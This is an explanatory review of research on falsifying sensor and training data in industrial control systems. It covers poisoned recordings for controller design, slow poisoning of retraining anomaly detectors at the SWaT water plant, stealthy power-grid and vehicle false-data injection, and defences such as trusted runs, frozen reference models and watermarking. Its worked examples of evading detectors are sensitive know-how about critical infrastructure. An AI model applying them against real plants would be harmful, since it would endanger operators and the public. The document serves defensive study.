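Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, asked which falsifications leave the defender's score exactly unchanged. Their defender computes how badly each plant allowed by prior knowledge fits the recording, weighting the residuals by the expected noise, and takes the smallest misfit as the score. If the defender knows nothing about B, an attacker who scales, mixes and shifts the readings can preserve this score for every possible recording only if the change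 is, after allowing for the noise, a fixed rotation or reflection. The change must also turn every plant the defender considers possible into another such plant.

In the simplest example, the attacker reverses the sign of every reading, so a reactor 10 degrees too hot appears 10 degrees too cold. The recording then fits x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − u(k) perfectly, and the engineer picks u = 0.7x to get a factor of 0.5. On the real reactor the factor is 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9, because the controller heats a reactor that is already too hot.

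Tsuboi and colleagues searched for the most harmful rotation or reflection against a simulated suspension system with four states. The clean design had a largest eigenvalue magnitude of 0.924. The attack raised it to 2.674, with an anomaly score of almost zero. An older gradient attack that changed the data by a similar amount reached 1.234 and had a score of about 22,000.

The new attack needs large changes to the data. When Tsuboi and colleagues penalised the size of the falsification, reducing it to a little over a third of the original, the eigenvalue fell to 0.990 and the loop was stable again. The older attack did more damage when the changes were small. In the new attack, the attacker can transform each reading as it arrives. Computing the most harmful transformation requires knowing the true plant, though reversing the signs does not.

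No test of the recording can solve this problem in general. Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson proved in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) that if an attacker can freely rewrite even one sensor's stored readings, some falsified recordings are identical to honest recordings from a different plant. A detector that accepts the honest recording must also accept the falsified one. Knowing that the attacker changed only a few sensors does not help, because the engineer does not know how the sensors should relate to one another.

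### Checks that use outside information

The attacks therefore depend on the engineers having nothing except the recording to go on. In practice they often have more.

Signing the recordings would reveal if an attacker changed the drift trial's result from 12 to 32 in transit or storage, but not if a compromised sensor reported 32 in the first place.

Checking a fitted model against *plausible parameter ranges* requires only some knowledge of the physics, and the engineer can fit a model for this purpose even if the design method doesn't use one. In Digge and colleagues' batch reactor, the diagonal entries of A are 1.178, 0.661, 0.560 and 0.849. Each entry describes how much of its own value a quantity keeps from one step to the next. With d = −2, the entries become −0.822, −1.339, −1.440 and −1.151. An engineer who expects the quantities to change gradually would reject these negative values,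 because they would tend to make each quantity reverse sign at every step.

An attack that reverses all the readings leaves A unchanged and flips the sign of B, so checking only whether A falls within its expected range would miss it. To catch it, the engineer needs to know the sign of B, for example that heating makes a reactor hotter. Tsuboi and colleagues assume that the defender has no such knowledge of B, and they list tighter prior knowledge as future work.

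*One trusted trial run* is a powerful check because the shift by dI has to be large. For a state x and any command u, the next state predicted from the falsified data is (A + dI)x + Bu, while the plant's actual next state is Ax + Bu. These differ by dx, which is at least twice the distance from the set point. If the reactor starts 10 degrees too hot, the prediction is wrong by at least 20 degrees after one step, and a thermometer read by hand would show the error. For reversed readings, the error is 2Bu, which is zero if the engineer gives no command. A trusted run should therefore start away from the set point and include commands that test each actuator.

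*Staged deployment* tests the finished controller while limiting the harm it can do. Suppose the staff start the real reactor 10 degrees too hot and limit heating and cooling to 10 degrees per step. Without the limit, the engineer who chose u = −2.7x would expect 27 degrees of cooling and a deviation of 5 after the first step. With cooling limited to 10 degrees, the apparent reactor should have a deviation of 32 − 10 = 22, but the thermometer shows a deviation of 2, an obvious mismatch. The limit also keeps the later swings within about 6 degrees.

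The limit offers less protection against the controller designed from reversed readings. With u = 0.7x, the deviation goes from 10 to 19, 33, 49 and 69 degrees, even though the heating never exceeds 10 degrees per step. Once the deviation passes 50 degrees, the drift exceeds the maximum cooling, so no controller can bring the reactor back. The staff have three steps to take over, so they need to decide beforehand what mismatch will make them do so.

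### Designing from data that may be false

If engineers cannot rule out false data, they can look for one controller that works for every plant the data might have come from. In *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation*, Kaminaga and Sasahara (2025) derived conditions for finding such a controller when the errors in the recorded commands and states have a known bound. A standard solver can check these conditions and compute the controller at the same time. If the errors meet a structural condition, as ordinary measurement noise does, the test finds a controller that achieves the paper's chosen form of stability whenever one exists. The method also removes a requirement in earlier work on measurement noise that the signal be much stronger than the noise.

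Such a guarantee can fail when an attacker changes the data by more than the assumed error bound. In the reactor example, suppose the engineer trusts everything in the falsified table except the drift trial's result of 32, which may be wrong by up to 5 degrees. The reactor's factor then lies between 2.7 and 3.7, and u = −3.2x stabilises every reactor in that range. But the attacker changed the reading by 20 degrees, so with this controller the real reactor has a factor of −2 and is unstable. If the engineer allows for errors of 20 degrees, the range runs from 1.2 to 5.2 and no single gain works for all of it. The method then finds no controller, so the engineer at least learns that the data are inadequate. Error bounds based on a sensor's ordinary noise are likely to be far too small to cover deliberate falsification.

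Shinohara and colleagues found that if an attacker can change recordings by any amount, unprotected recordings do not improve the worst-case guarantee a designer can give. The designer also cannot use the stored data to guarantee that an output will stay within its safety limits if the attacker could have rewritten that output's records. The researchers recommend protected storage for every output that has a hard safety limit.

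Secure DeePC builds on data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), which plans a few steps ahead by combining stretches of old recordings. It starts with only the protected recordings and adds a tiny random signal to the commands to keep them varied. Meanwhile, it collects live measurements from all sensors and learns how the unprotected outputs depend on the commands and the protected outputs. It then applies this relation to the old recording to reconstruct what the unprotected sensors should have shown. The difference from the stored values reveals the falsification, and the controller then switches to the repaired data.

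The simulated system was a pendulum balanced on a cart. The records of the cart's position and the pendulum's angle were protected, but the record of the cart's speed was not. The attacker falsified the speed record by subtracting the position from it. Ordinary DeePC became unstable in all 20 trials. A controller that used only the protected records followed its targets but exceeded the speed limit around 5 and 15 seconds into the run. Secure DeePC exceeded the limit slightly at the start, before it had repaired the data, and stayed within every limit afterwards.

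The repair requires that the plant's full state can be determined from the protected sensors' readings over time, and that the live measurements have not been falsified. An attacker who also falsified the live speed readings could corrupt the relation that the controller learns. Exact reconstruction also requires noise-free measurements. Shinohara and colleagues leave noisy data and combined attacks on stored and live readings to future work.

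## A water plant's attack detector that keeps retraining

An engineer might use recordings to design a controller just once, but an attack detector often retrains on the plant's newest readings, so an attacker who controls a gauge gets another chance to poison the training data at every update. Much of the research on this problem uses data from a small water plant in Singapore.

### The plant and its detector

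The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, purifies about five gallons of water a minute in six stages, each with its own controller. Its public dataset records the state of 51 sensors and actuators every second, over seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks. In one attack, the reported level of the first tank rises by 1 mm every second. The controller reacts as if the tank were filling, so the real level falls, which can damage the pump that draws from the tank.

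Some of the plant's checks are handwritten rules. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from a set of 23. One is that if the first tank's level is 500 mm or less, its inlet valve should be open 12 seconds later. Such rules cover only the relationships that engineers thought to write down, which is one reason to add a detector that learns from data.

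A common choice is an *autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to compress normal readings in a small middle layer and then reconstruct them. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) describes one that takes in 20 time steps of four signals, compresses these 80 numbers to 53 and then rebuilds the 80. The middle layer is too small to copy everything, so the network has to rely on regularities in the training data, such as a tank level that rises while the inlet valve is open. It reconstructs readings accurately when they follow these regularities and poorly when they don't.

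The detector calculates residuals using the network's reconstruction as the prediction. It raises an alarm if the largest residual among the signals stays above a threshold throughout a short window. In most of the tests below, each signal's normal range has a width of 1 and the threshold is 0.2, so a reconstruction has to be wrong by more than a fifth of the normal range to raise an alarm.

### How false readings become normal

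Pumps wear out, gauges drift and operators change how they run a plant, so a detector trained on old readings treats more and more ordinary behaviour as suspicious. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) cites a comparison of two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed. The testbed had changed enough to make a detector trained on the older data useless, and retraining on newer data solved the problem.

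Kravchik and colleagues assume that operators retrain only on readings that raised no alarm. This keeps sudden attacks out of the training data but lets slow changes in, because retraining is meant to track them.

Suppose a very simple detector learns only the mean of one reading. The mean starts at 50, and each update moves it a tenth of the way to the newest reading:

new mean = old mean + 0.1 × (reading − old mean)

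The alarm sounds if a reading differs from the mean by more than 5, so a false reading of 70 would set it off. The attacker instead keeps every reading exactly 5 above the current mean, which raises the mean by 0.5 per update.

| Update | False reading | New mean | Drift from the original mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 50.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 57.5 | 53 | 3 |
| 7 | 58 | 53.5 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 69.5 | 65 | 15 |

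After 30 updates the mean is 65, and a reading of 70 passes. Thirty updates take a month if the detector retrains daily and about seven months if it retrains weekly. A second alarm that sounds when the mean has drifted more than 3 from its original value would go off at the seventh update.

The shifted mean also creates a problem for the attacker, who can never let a true reading through after the tenth update because a reading of 50 is then more than 5 from the mean and sets off the alarm. An autoencoder is flexible enough to learn to accept both the false readings and the true ones. Kravchik and colleagues counted a poisoning as successful only if the detector accepted both.

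### Two ways to compute the false readings

Moshe Kravchik and co-workers published three studies of this attack between 2020 and 2022. Their attacker controls a sensor, knows everything about the detector and wants a planned attack to pass without an alarm. The sensor sends the same false readings to the controller and the detector, so the readings affect the plant immediately and the detector's training later.

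*Interpolation* is the simpler method. The attacker starts from a harmless sequence of readings and tries one halfway between it and the planned attack. If that would raise an alarm, the attacker tries smaller steps until a sequence passes, then adds that sequence to the training data, retrains a copy of the detector and takes the next step from there.

*Back-gradient optimisation* computes how a small change in a false sequence would affect the retrained network's error on the planned attack. This is hard because training adjusts the weights many times without storing the intermediate values. The method starts from the final weights and reverses the training one step at a time, adding up the effect of the change. In the 2021 tests, each iteration took 53 to 84 seconds, compared with 28 to 47 for interpolation.

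### Why the first study found the detector resilient

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried both methods on the ten SWaT attacks that suited their test, all of which falsified sensor readings. Neither method could hide any of the ten at full size. Most attacks set a sensor reading far outside its range in the training data. On a scale where normal readings run from 0 to 1, one attack set a tank level reading to 1.814.

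When Kravchik and Shabtai reduced the size of the attacks, four of the ten got past the detector. One of these needed no poisoning because its residual was already below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 stopped that attack, and adding two related signals to the model stopped the other three. They concluded that detectors based on a plant's physics "cannot easily be manipulated".

A year later, Kravchik and colleagues got very different results when they tested seven SWaT attacks against detectors that took in 2, 10, 20 or 30 time steps. Interpolation hid the attack in 25 of the 28 combinations, and back-gradient optimisation hid it in 20. Many attacks needed only a few false sequences, though some needed more than 30.

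Several things had changed. The seven attacks were all on water levels, so the new set left out the attacks on flow and pressure sensors, which had included the most extreme values. The dataset did not show the true water levels during the attacks, so the researchers re-created each attack by applying the same kind of change to normal recordings. The largest change was as wide as the sensor's normal range. They also trained the detector differently, first on all the normal data and then again on recent data plus the false sequences.

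The milder attacks are probably an important reason for the higher success rate, since Kravchik and Shabtai had blamed most of their failures on extreme values. They can't be the only reason, though. In 2020, two attacks on the first tank's level failed even at a quarter of the normal range once the model included four signals. In 2021, interpolation hid both attacks from a model of the same four signals, at every sequence length. The changes in training probably helped too, but no test separates the two causes.

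### A plant that reacts to the poisoning

In a real plant, the controller responds to a false level reading, which changes the real level and the reading of every other sensor that depends on it. The detector may then raise an alarm because of those other readings. In a recording, the other readings stay the same when the level reading is falsified.

In 2022, Kravchik and colleagues repeated the tests on recordings from two more water systems, with similar success. They then attacked a running simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant that researchers often use as a benchmark. In one attack, a flow sensor at a separator reads too high for almost three hours. The controller closes a valve to compensate, and liquid builds up in the separator. When the false readings stop, the valve opens, and the surge of liquid into the next vessel forces the plant to shut down.

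| Attack on the simulated plant | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning | False sequences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 349 | 71 | 5 |
| 3 | 73 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 133 | 0 | 4 |

All four attacks succeeded. The 71 remaining alerts came just before the shutdown, too late to help an operator. However, the attacker needed much more preparation than with recordings. The false sequences could shut the plant down too early, so the researchers trained two extra models, one to predict how the other signals would react and one to predict a shutdown. They used only interpolation, because back-gradient optimisation was too unpredictable on this plant.

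The attacker's knowledge of the detector also matters. In 70 tests on artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues computed false sequences for an autoencoder and used them to train a convolutional network, a different type of model. The planned attack set off the alarm every time, but the false sequences reduced the residual about as much as they had on the autoencoder. Keeping the type of detector secret would therefore help, but it is a weak defence by itself.

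### Limiting how far the detector can move

Kravchik and colleagues tested three defences. Lowering the detection threshold forces the attacker to take smaller steps and makes some attacks impossible. On the SWaT data, the threshold could fall from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Giving the detector longer sequences of readings also helped, and reduced overall detection accuracy only slightly. The F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.846 for single readings to 0.828 for sequences of 30.

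The third defence runs two detectors with different sequence lengths and raises an alarm if either detects a possible attack. On artificial signals, an attacker needed eight false sequences to poison the short-sequence detector alone, five for the long-sequence one alone, and 62 for both together. An attacker with enough time can still poison both detectors because they keep retraining.

The network's design can also set a fixed limit on what poisoning can make the detector accept. The autoencoder's outputs must stay between −1 and 1, while normal readings run from −0.5 to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.2, any reading that stays above 1.2 sets off the alarm, however long the poisoning has lasted. Kravchik and colleagues found that without such a limit, an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept any attack on their artificial signals. They consider this impractical in a real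 plant, where natural changes would gradually undo the poisoning and staff would have more time to notice it.

The drift alarm in the earlier example sets a tighter limit because it compares the detector with its original state. It will also go off when equipment has aged, so someone needs to check the gauge against an independent measurement before resetting the alarm's baseline. If staff reset the baseline each time without checking, the alarm sounds at updates 7, 14, 21 and 28, and the mean still reaches 65 at update 30. Robust averaging, which discounts a few extreme values, would not help because all the attacker's readings are false and none looks extreme.

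An autoencoder has thousands of weights and no single mean to watch. Operators can instead keep a *frozen reference model*, a copy of the detector that never retrains, and run it alongside the current one. The frozen model needs a wider threshold to allow for ageing. In the example, with a threshold of 10 around the original mean of 50, it would raise the alarm at the twelfth false reading, 60.5.

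Engineers can also use the frozen model to test updates. Before putting a retrained detector into service, they can run both versions on recordings of past attacks. If the new version misses an attack that the frozen one catches, they should find out why before using it. The recordings need protection from tampering, and testing on them won't reveal poisoning that hides a new kind of attack. None of the three studies tested drift alarms or frozen models, so they provide no success rates for comparing these defences with the others.

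### When attack data get into the training set

All of this assumes that readings that raise an alarm stay out of the training data. But someone may mislabel an attack as normal, or merge the wrong files when exporting old records. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the effect by adding SWaT attack readings to the normal data used to train eleven types of detector. They added attack readings equal to between 1% and 10% of the normal data.

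| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder for single readings | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The sequence autoencoder was the best detector on clean data, but adding 1% of attack readings cut its score to about 0.44. The local outlier factor compares each reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data, so an attack reading looks normal once similar ones are included. PCA summarises all the readings with a few fixed patterns, which a small share of bad data barely changes.

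Ozbek and colleagues used the dataset's attack readings unchanged. An attacker who tailored false readings to PCA might do more damage, and they cite older research on network traffic in which attacks distorted PCA-based detectors. They also set the alarm thresholds using clean data, which a plant with corrupted records may not have. Even so, PCA trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 140 for the sequence autoencoder, so running it as a second detector would add little computation.

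### Evading a detector that does not retrain

Freezing a detector stops poisoning through retraining, but an attacker can still evade it at run time. Jia and colleagues attacked fixed detectors on SWaT and on WADI, a water distribution testbed. The detectors predicted the next readings with a recurrent neural network and raised an alarm based on the cumulative sum of the prediction errors. An attacker who knew the neural network added small, computed changes to the sensor and actuator values. A search program then adjusted the actuator values until the data also passed the plant's handwritten rules.

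These changes reduced the detectors' accuracy by more than 50% on average. Jia and colleagues then trained the detectors on examples of the attack, but this generally helped only when the changes were large.

Evasion often requires access to more of the plant than poisoning does. The poisoning attacker in the SWaT tests controlled one sensor. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises two studies of evasion. In one, Zizzo and colleagues hid SWaT attacks by falsifying an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors. In the other, Erba and colleagues found that replaying old readings worked poorly if the attacker controlled less than 95% of the monitored signals. According to Kravchik and colleagues, the attackers in both studies could also send the detector different values from those the controller received. But evasion doesn't take months of preparation, and the attacker doesn't have to know when the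 detector retrains.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* proposes another form of evasion that changes when messages arrive at a network detector without changing their contents. Signing the readings would not reveal the changed timing unless the detector also checked a signed timestamp.

### Detection on a real plant

Lower thresholds are useful only if operators can tolerate the false alarms. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared eleven detectors with the false-alarm rate limited to 0.1%. At one decision every 30 seconds, this allows about three false alarms a day, while a limit of 1% would allow about 29. Blakely tested the detectors on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process and on recordings from a real liquid-sodium test loop, and added the same kinds of falsification to both.

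The two neural detectors, one of them an autoencoder, did much worse on the real sodium loop than in the simulation. For a slowly drifting sensor with occasional dropouts, the better of the two flagged all the falsified readings in the simulation but only 10% on the loop. Its highest detection rate for any falsification on the loop was 12%. The best of the simpler statistical detectors, which included PCA, still detected 100% of the falsified readings for seven of the nine falsifications. These rates count individual readings, so an attack with a low rate may still set off an alarm at some point.

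No detector caught replayed readings on either system. Both systems ran at a steady state, so old readings probably looked much like current ones. The comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from using a simulator, because the two systems are different kinds of plant.

### Deciding which sensors to check first

Few plants can verify every sensor by hand. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, October 2026) ranks groups of sensors by how much harm an attacker could do through them without being noticed. It defines a *visibility margin*, the smallest change in the detector's residual per unit of harm to a prediction that operators rely on. A low margin means the detector would barely respond to a harmful change.

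Suppose a tank has two gauges. The detector checks the difference between their readings, and a model uses the average to decide when to run a pump. If an attacker raises one reading by 8 cm, the difference changes by 8 cm and the average by 4 cm, so the margin is 8/4 = 2. If the attacker raises both readings by 8 cm, the average changes by 8 cm but the difference stays the same, so the margin is 0/8 = 0. For more complex models, the method does the same calculation using their local rates of change.

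On recordings from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels, the detector caught 82.8% of random changes to a single channel. But it had a blind spot in 64.7% of the cases examined, where a small coordinated change could alter a prediction about the rig's condition while leaving the residual almost the same. Each case combined one to four compromised channels with one such prediction. Power grids have a similar weakness, in that some false readings are mathematically undetectable.

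Chebolu and colleagues then used the margin to choose which cases to test with a full attack. In 94 of the 680 cases, an attack could make the rig look healthier than it was without raising an alarm. The first ten checks found a median of four such cases when ordered by margin, two when ordered by how close the detector already was to its alarm, and none in random order. With 100 checks, ordering by margin found 15 and random order found 13, so the ranking is mainly useful when staff can check only a few cases.

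A simpler ranking, based only on how strongly each sensor group affects the prediction, also found four in the first ten checks. Unlike this ranking, the margin shows which changes the detector would miss, and so where another check would help. The study did not include retraining, which could change the ranking after every update.

Chebolu and colleagues also tested the method on crop-yield data with five sources, including rainfall, fertiliser use and the area planted. The detector had harmful blind spots for six of the 31 possible combinations of sources. Directly checking fertiliser use reduced these to two, and directly checking the area planted as well removed them all.

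## Power grid and vehicle readings falsified without an alarm

A power grid has far more meters than the tank with two gauges, and its readings are checked more thoroughly. But an attacker who knows how the readings depend on one another can still falsify them together without raising an alarm.

### Estimating the state of a grid

Grid operators need to know the voltage at every *bus*, a point where lines, generators or customers connect. Some buses have no meter, and the existing meters are noisy, so a program in the control centre computes the voltages that best fit all the readings together. In its simplest form, the program assumes

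z = Hx + noise

Here x is the list of unknown voltages, z is the list of readings, and each row of the matrix H gives what one meter should show for a given x. There are more readings than unknowns, so the readings rarely agree exactly. The program picks the estimate x̂ that minimizes the sum of the squared entries of the residual z − Hx̂, and sounds an alarm if that residual is too large.

In 2009, Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that this alarm has an exact blind spot. The attacker picks any shift c in the state and adds a = Hc to the readings. The control centre then receives

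z + Hc = H(x + c) + noise

which is what honest meters would have shown if the state had been x + c. The estimate moves by exactly c, and the residual does not change at all. For their attack on vehicles, ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, start from the same theorem.

Suppose an unknown x has a true value of 1, and two equally accurate meters measure it, one reading x and the other 2x. The best estimate of x is (first reading + 2 × second reading)/5.

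| Falsification | Readings | Estimate | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 and 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| First meter +0.5 | 1.5 and 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.45 |
| First meter +0.5, second +1.0 | 1.5 and 3.0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Changing only the first meter makes the two readings inconsistent, so the residual rises sharply but the estimate barely changes. But changing both meters in the right proportion makes the estimate 50% too high and leaves no residual.

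If the operator protects the second meter, the attacker can change only the first. With an alarm threshold of 0.3, the largest change that does not trigger the alarm is about 0.34, which moves the estimate by only 0.07. In a larger grid, each protected meter rules out every shift c that would change its reading. Ruling out all shifts takes at least as many protected readings as there are unknowns, so protecting a few meters narrows the attacker's choices but still leaves some.

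Power flows in a real grid are not a linear function of the voltages, and most attacks have required detailed knowledge of the network. The attack in *Impact of Solar Integration on Grid Security* (2025) falsifies load and solar readings to overload power lines. The false changes add up to zero and are consistent with the physics of the grid, so they pass the operator's check. But the attacker has to know the true loads and line flows, the layout of the network and the capacity of the solar plants.

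### An attack learned from the compromised meters

*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack without most of these requirements. The attacker controls some of the meters and has recordings of their past readings, but knows nothing about the grid's layout or the control centre's alarms. In place of H, the attacker uses a regression on the recordings to estimate roughly how the power readings vary with the voltages. The attacker then trains two neural networks against each other. One produces false readings that roughly respect these relationships, and the other is trained to tell them from real ones.

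The researchers simulated a standard test grid of 300 buses, 87 of them with meters, using a year of hourly demand from the US grid operator PJM. The attacker controlled 10%, 30%, 60% or all of the metered buses. On average, 83% of the attacked hours passed the usual residual test, and 84% passed a typical machine-learning detector. The attack distorted the control centre's estimate of where customers were using electricity by 22% of total demand. This figure counts both overestimates and underestimates, so moving 11% of the demand from some buses to others would produce it.

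The researchers set the alarms to go off in about 5% of normal hours, or about once a day. An attack that evades them 83% of the time would cause about four alarms over a full day. An operator who tracked the alarm rate could notice the increase within days, but a brief attack would be much harder to spot.

Uncompromised meters gave less protection than the two-meter example suggests. They stopped an earlier attack that generates complete sets of readings without a model of the physics. That attack passed the residual test 96% of the time when the attacker controlled every metered bus, but never when the attacker controlled only some. The attack by Islam and colleagues passed 82% to 88% of the time with partial control. Detectors that check the readings against power-flow equations did better than the others, but the best of them still missed this attack 74% of the time.

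### False data in learned grid control

The physical effect of false data depends on how the control software responds. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, tested a controller that had learned by trial and error to keep voltages within 5% of their nominal value. It adjusted the solar inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries on a simulated local network with 123 buses every hour. The attacker had full knowledge of the controller and could falsify each voltage reading by up to 10% of nominal. Over 50 simulated days, the attack raised the number of voltage violations from 650 to 5,437.

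The direction of the changes mattered more than their size. A cruder attack, which computed its changes in one step instead of 20, pushed 92% of the falsified readings to the maximum change, compared with 44% for the stronger attack, but caused only 3,000 violations.

When Chung and Zhang trained a controller on readings falsified by the stronger attack, neither attack caused any violations. They did not test whether a residual alarm would have caught the falsified readings. The attacks changed the voltage readings without adjusting the related power readings to match, so a state estimator might well have flagged them.

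Load forecasts are more exposed because some of their inputs, such as weather data, never go through the state estimator. Operators often get weather data from outside services without strong authentication. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (Chao, Ma and Zhang, 2025) studies forecasts that help operators restore power after a blackout. In its simulation, a 123-bus network had split into four *microgrids*, small sections that can run on their own, and operators reconnected customers in stages. The attacker altered the few weather values that most influenced the forecast. An attacker without access to the model can find these values by querying it repeatedly.

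| Microgrid | Fewest altered values that made the restoration fail | Load left without power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 81.0% |

A forecast error of less than 1% could cause a failure. In a run with eight altered values, the plan for the second stage in microgrid 4 allowed for 2,822 kW, but the actual load was 2,844 kW, and the inverters that balance the microgrid could not increase their output fast enough to cover the difference. A gap of 21 kW in the first stage did no harm, because at that point the inverters were limited only by their maximum output. The attack did not change the order in which the plan reconnected customers, so operators would have had little reason to suspect the plan. Chao and colleagues suggest letting other generators carry more of the early load, so that the balancing inverters keep more capacity in reserve.

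An attacker can also poison the forecasting model's training data. In *Mind the Intention* (2026), the attacker planted a backdoor in a solar forecasting model and later triggered it to make the forecast too high. On a simulated 33-bus network, this did not affect the voltage-control settings, but the batteries charged too little in advance, the operator had to buy power at peak prices, and the network had to cut back electric-car charging in the evening. When the network could not cut back charging, the planning program found no workable schedule.

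### Errors that build up in a moving vehicle

The grid calculation treats each set of readings separately, but a vehicle's estimator predicts the current state from the last estimate and the last command, then corrects the prediction by a fraction of the residual. An offset that fits the readings at one moment may therefore conflict with the prediction at the next. To leave the residual exactly unchanged, the offset must follow the plant's dynamics, c(k+1) = Ac(k).

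Mo and Sinopoli showed in 2010 how to build stealthy attacks on systems of this kind. Their attacker needed full knowledge of the plant, the estimator and its settings, and the noise statistics.

An attacker who accepts a small residual can still do a lot of harm. Suppose a car steers toward the centre of its lane, and its estimator corrects each prediction by half the residual. The attacker makes the sensor report at every step that the car is 10 cm to the right of the centre. The estimator predicted 0, so the residual is 10 cm, below an alarm threshold of 15 cm. The new estimate is 5 cm to the right, so the controller moves the car 5 cm to the left.

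The estimator now predicts that the car is back at the centre, and the next false reading triggers the same correction. After 50 steps, the car is 2.5 m left of the centre, and the residual has never exceeded 10 cm.

The error keeps growing because a car does not return to the centre of its lane without steering. Ud din and colleagues proved that a constant small residual causes unlimited error in such quantities, but only limited error in quantities that settle by themselves. If the car's offset naturally halved at each step, the error in the example would never exceed 5 cm. In an unstable plant, the error would grow faster, but the attacker would need larger and larger falsifications and would eventually set off an alarm.

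### An attack learned from recordings of normal driving

The attacker in the vehicle study has only recordings of normal driving, with no model of the vehicle, its estimator or its alarms. An autoencoder trained on the recordings substitutes for the vehicle's estimator by predicting what the falsified sensor should show. Another network learns to move the reading as far from the true value as possible while keeping it close to that prediction and consistent with the other sensors. The attacker also needs to overwrite messages on the vehicle's internal network, which is possible when the messages are not authenticated.

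The first test falsified the sideways position reading of a simulated small electric car changing lanes at 20 km/h. The car drifted as much as 2.51 m off course and spent 3.37 seconds outside its lane. The residual alarm went off for 0.7% of the readings, slightly less than the 0.9% without an attack.

The researchers also tried five published intrusion detectors, each set to a false-alarm rate of 1%. The two that monitored only the falsified signal flagged 0.1% of the attacked readings. The other three compared several signals and flagged between 23% and 28%, because the car's real movement showed up in the other sensors. Two of these three had been trained on labelled examples of this attack.

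ud din and colleagues stress that even these detectors missed about three quarters of the attacked readings. But a detector that normally flags one reading in 100 and suddenly flags 25 gives a clear warning to any system that counts flags over a short window. The warning might still come too late if most of the flags appear only after the car has drifted.

The second closed-loop test connected a simulated Scania truck on cruise control to real vehicle-network hardware. The truck's speed deviated from normal by at most 7.7 km/h, which occurred 965 seconds into the run, and only 0.43% of the residuals crossed the threshold. The researchers also generated false readings from recordings of a real Kenworth truck, but did not attack a vehicle on the road.

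### Looking for a secret signal

These alarms check only the readings that arrive. A defender can also add a small random signal to the commands and look for its trace in the readings, a method that control engineers call *watermarking*. Readings replayed from yesterday carry the trace of yesterday's signal instead of today's, so watermarking could expose replays even in a plant at steady state.

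Algikar, Fenu and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants*, designed such a defence for companies that manage many small generators and batteries as one power plant. These companies usually have no model of the grid. The company makes small secret changes to the power output of some devices and measures the voltage at others. The responses show how strongly the changes should affect each voltage. At every step, the detector multiplies the expected voltage change by the measured one, and then it adds up the results:

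T = sum of (expected change × measured change)

If the trace is present, T is large and positive. If it is missing, T is close to zero.

Suppose the signal should move the voltage up or down by 1 unit at each step, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. After 100 steps, T averages 100 with the trace and 0 without it, with a standard deviation of 20 in both cases. A threshold of 50 gives the wrong answer about 0.6% of the time. If the signal is half as strong, a threshold halfway between the new averages is wrong about 11% of the time, and getting back to 0.6% takes 400 steps.

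A stronger signal therefore reveals an attack sooner, but it also disturbs the grid more. Algikar and colleagues use a learning program to choose the signal's strength, with a penalty that grows with the square of the signal's size. In simulations of networks with 13 and 123 buses, the program learned to shrink the signal to about a tenth of its size without making detection worse.

Finding the trace shows only that the true readings are still getting through. An attacker can add 8 cm to every true reading of a tank, or Hc to the readings of a grid, and leave the trace in place. Defending against such attacks still requires protected meters or independent measurements. The company also has to measure the normal response to its signal while nobody is falsifying the voltages, or it will look for the wrong trace.

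### Attackers who learn the plant

The defence also fails if the attacker can read the commands. *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues, 2018) analyses an attacker who first listens to the commands and readings to learn how the plant responds. The attacker then sends harmful commands to the plant and feeds the controller readings from a simulated copy. The simulation uses the controller's real commands, so the false readings show the effect of any secret signal in those commands. The controller can detect the attack only through errors in the attacker's model of the plant.

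For a plant with one state, x(k+1) = ax(k) + u(k) + noise, the attacker has to estimate a. The controller knows the true value and checks whether its prediction errors have their usual variance. During a long attack, with an estimate â, the variance is too high by

(â − a)² × (mean square of the false readings)

The attack goes undetected if this excess is smaller than the test's tolerance δ. If the attacker estimates a by least squares from L steps of listening, the chance of success is at least

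1 − 2/(1 + δβ)^(L/2)

where 1/β is the mean square of the false readings. With δ = 0.1 and β = 1.1, values from one of the paper's examples, the attacker has at least a 30% chance after 20 steps of listening, 75% after 40 and 99% after 100.

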